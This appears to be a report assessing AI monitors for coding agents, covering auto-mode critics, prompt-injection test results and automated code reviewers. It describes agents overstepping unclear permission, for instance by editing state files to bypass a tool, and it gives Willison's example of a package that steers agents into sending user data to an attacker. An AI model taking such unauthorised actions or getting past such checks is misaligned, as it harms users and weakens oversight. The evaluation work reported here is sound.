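Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes switching from auto mode to checking each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If other users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

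Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organization, also looked for weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the critic, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the critic caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

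| Tool and models | No critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents the zero result as evidence for auto mode, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so the test could hardly show what its critic adds. The Codex result is more informative about a veto's value, because Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, so the comparison between the two companies may no longer hold.

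### Why an independent test found far more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests for software operations tasks that made the user's goal clear but left the permitted targets, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. They then compared each of the agents' 253 actions that changed something with a reference judgement of what the user had authorized. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

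The three main figures for auto mode measure different things:

| Test | Unsafe actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overreaching actions from staff sessions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions that exceeded unclear permission | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Part of the gap comes from actions that the critic never reviews. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Agents often made such edits when the usual command was unavailable. For example, an agent that could not delete a resource with the proper tool might edit the file that recorded the system's state. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on clean-up tasks, where this happened most. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review and reverse them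 through version control, but that helps less if an edit has an effect before anyone looks at it.

But the exemption explains only a small part of the difference. The critic still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions among the 160 it reviewed, so most of the difference must come from the cases themselves. The testers in Anthropic's trial saw commands that were dangerous on their face, and the 52 staff cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Both sets favour actions that are recognizably wrong. Ji and colleagues chose cases in which the same command could be safe or unsafe depending on what the user meant. Such cases expose the critic's known tendency to misjudge what a user has consented to.

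The false-block rate is just as important. Of the actions it reviewed, the critic blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues say their test used a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figures, and few everyday requests are likely to be as ambiguous as those in the test. But the result suggests that users can make the critic more accurate by stating exactly what the agent may change.

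Anthropic has since strengthened the critic, so the 81% figure may be out of date. However, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October paper on approval systems for coding agents, notes that permitted file operations in the working directory still skip the critic. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps.

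### Sandboxes and judgement

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argued in March against relying on a model for this protection at all, because its verdicts are too unpredictable to stop prompt injection. He wrote that coding agents should instead run by default in a sandbox that restricts file and network access through fixed rules. One of his examples was a rule that let agents install the packages a project lists as requirements. Attackers had compromised a popular package, LiteLLM, the day he published the post. If a project's list did not fix the package's version, an agent could have installed the malicious release with the critic's approval.

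Anthropic's August results only partly changed Willison's view. In his response to the new default, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous ones, and wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the program meant to download them sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks like a normal part of the job. A sandbox that allowed connections only to a few known destinations could stop the theft even if nobody recognized the program as malicious.

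People turn off fixed limits that get in their way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which removes most of the protection. A sandbox that allows file deletion also doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

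Codex combines the two approaches, with a programmed boundary for most actions and a model's judgement for exceptions. Internally, OpenAI requires the sandbox and adds a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*. This leaves the critic fewer decisions to get wrong, but Willison's concern remains because a mistaken approval still lets an action out of the sandbox. OpenAI therefore advises users who face many reviews to make narrow changes to the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the critic to approve more.

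Some companies using Claude Code have similarly added fixed rules. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands outright and leave the critic to judge the rest. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

### Advice on finished code

Code review poses a different problem, because the work is already written and a developer usually decides what to do with the critic's findings. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI reviewer that comments on pull requests, which are changes submitted for inclusion in a project. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, in addition to all of OpenAI's own.

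OpenAI tuned this reviewer for precision, the share of its comments that are correct, and accepted that it would miss some bugs. The reasoning is that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

Here *P* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost saved by fixing the problem, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the additional harm of a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore comment only when

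P > (V + F) / (S + F)

If fixing a bug saves 10 units, checking a comment uses 1 and a false alarm wastes another 2, the reviewer should be at least 25% sure that the bug is real before commenting. If checking took no time, the threshold would be about 17%. The threshold for commenting has the same form as the threshold for a veto, except that it also counts the human time spent checking every comment, including the correct ones. A correct comment about a typing error in a private notebook can fail this test because fixing the error saves almost nothing.

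OpenAI's reviewer model found more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure includes both correct and mistaken comments, so it doesn't measure how often authors acted on correct ones. Authors may have ignored the other 47.3% because the comments were wrong, the problems were too small to matter, or they overlooked something serious. If every comment had blocked the change, authors would have had to resolve or dispute those comments too. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

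Comments on code written entirely by Codex led to changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, but when they tested it with different amounts of computation, it consistently found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster as the computation shrank. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed that code, so shared blind spots are one possible explanation.

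Advice can in effect become a decision if people trust it too much. OpenAI warns that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. A lack of comments is especially weak evidence of safety when the reviewer is tuned to stay silent if it is unsure.

### From comments to blocked changes

By September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly putting every pull request through an automated security review that could block it without human involvement. This comes from Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a short summary of an article in *The New Stack*. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux argues that the review lets engineers spend more of their attention on planning and design. The summary describes the review models as "superhuman" on benchmarks but gives no recall, false-block rate or appeals procedure, so this second-hand account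 doesn't show how well the veto works.

A veto limited to security is easier to justify than one over code quality in general, because a vulnerability can do far more harm than a delayed change. OpenAI's security review for customers is closer to advice. It posts its findings on the pull request, which OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* calls "a starting point", and gives evidence and suggested repairs in a separate report.

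The internet company Cloudflare decides rule by rule whether its review agents can block a code change or only advise. Up to seven specialized agents check each proposed change for problems such as security flaws, poor performance or breaches of the company's engineering standards. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is and posts a single comment. Findings based on a standard that the company has approved but not yet enforced are only recommendations. Once the company enforces the standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the change when it breaches a "must" requirement, depending on severity.

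In its first months, the system flagged nearly 230,000 breaches of the standards, and the reviewer withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. The counts don't show how many findings were correct. The design lets developers see how a new rule behaves as advice, and object to its mistakes, before it can stop their work.

Some projects now also let an AI reviewer approve changes. The machine-learning project PyTorch lets an AI reviewer called GreenLight approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight is modelled on a system at Meta that automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, while people continue to review risky ones. Anthropic entered the same market in November with Claude Ship, a set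 of agents that review pull requests. In *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, Smith (2026) presents it as a response to agents that write code faster than teams can check it.

Giving a critic the power to approve code makes its missed bugs more serious than its false alarms. If a human must approve every change, that person may still catch a bug the critic misses. But when the critic's approval is sufficient, the bug goes straight into the project, while a false alarm only sends the change to a human who would have reviewed it without the critic. A reviewer tuned for precision, like OpenAI's advisory one, would therefore need to be much more cautious about approving code before it could safely take on this role.
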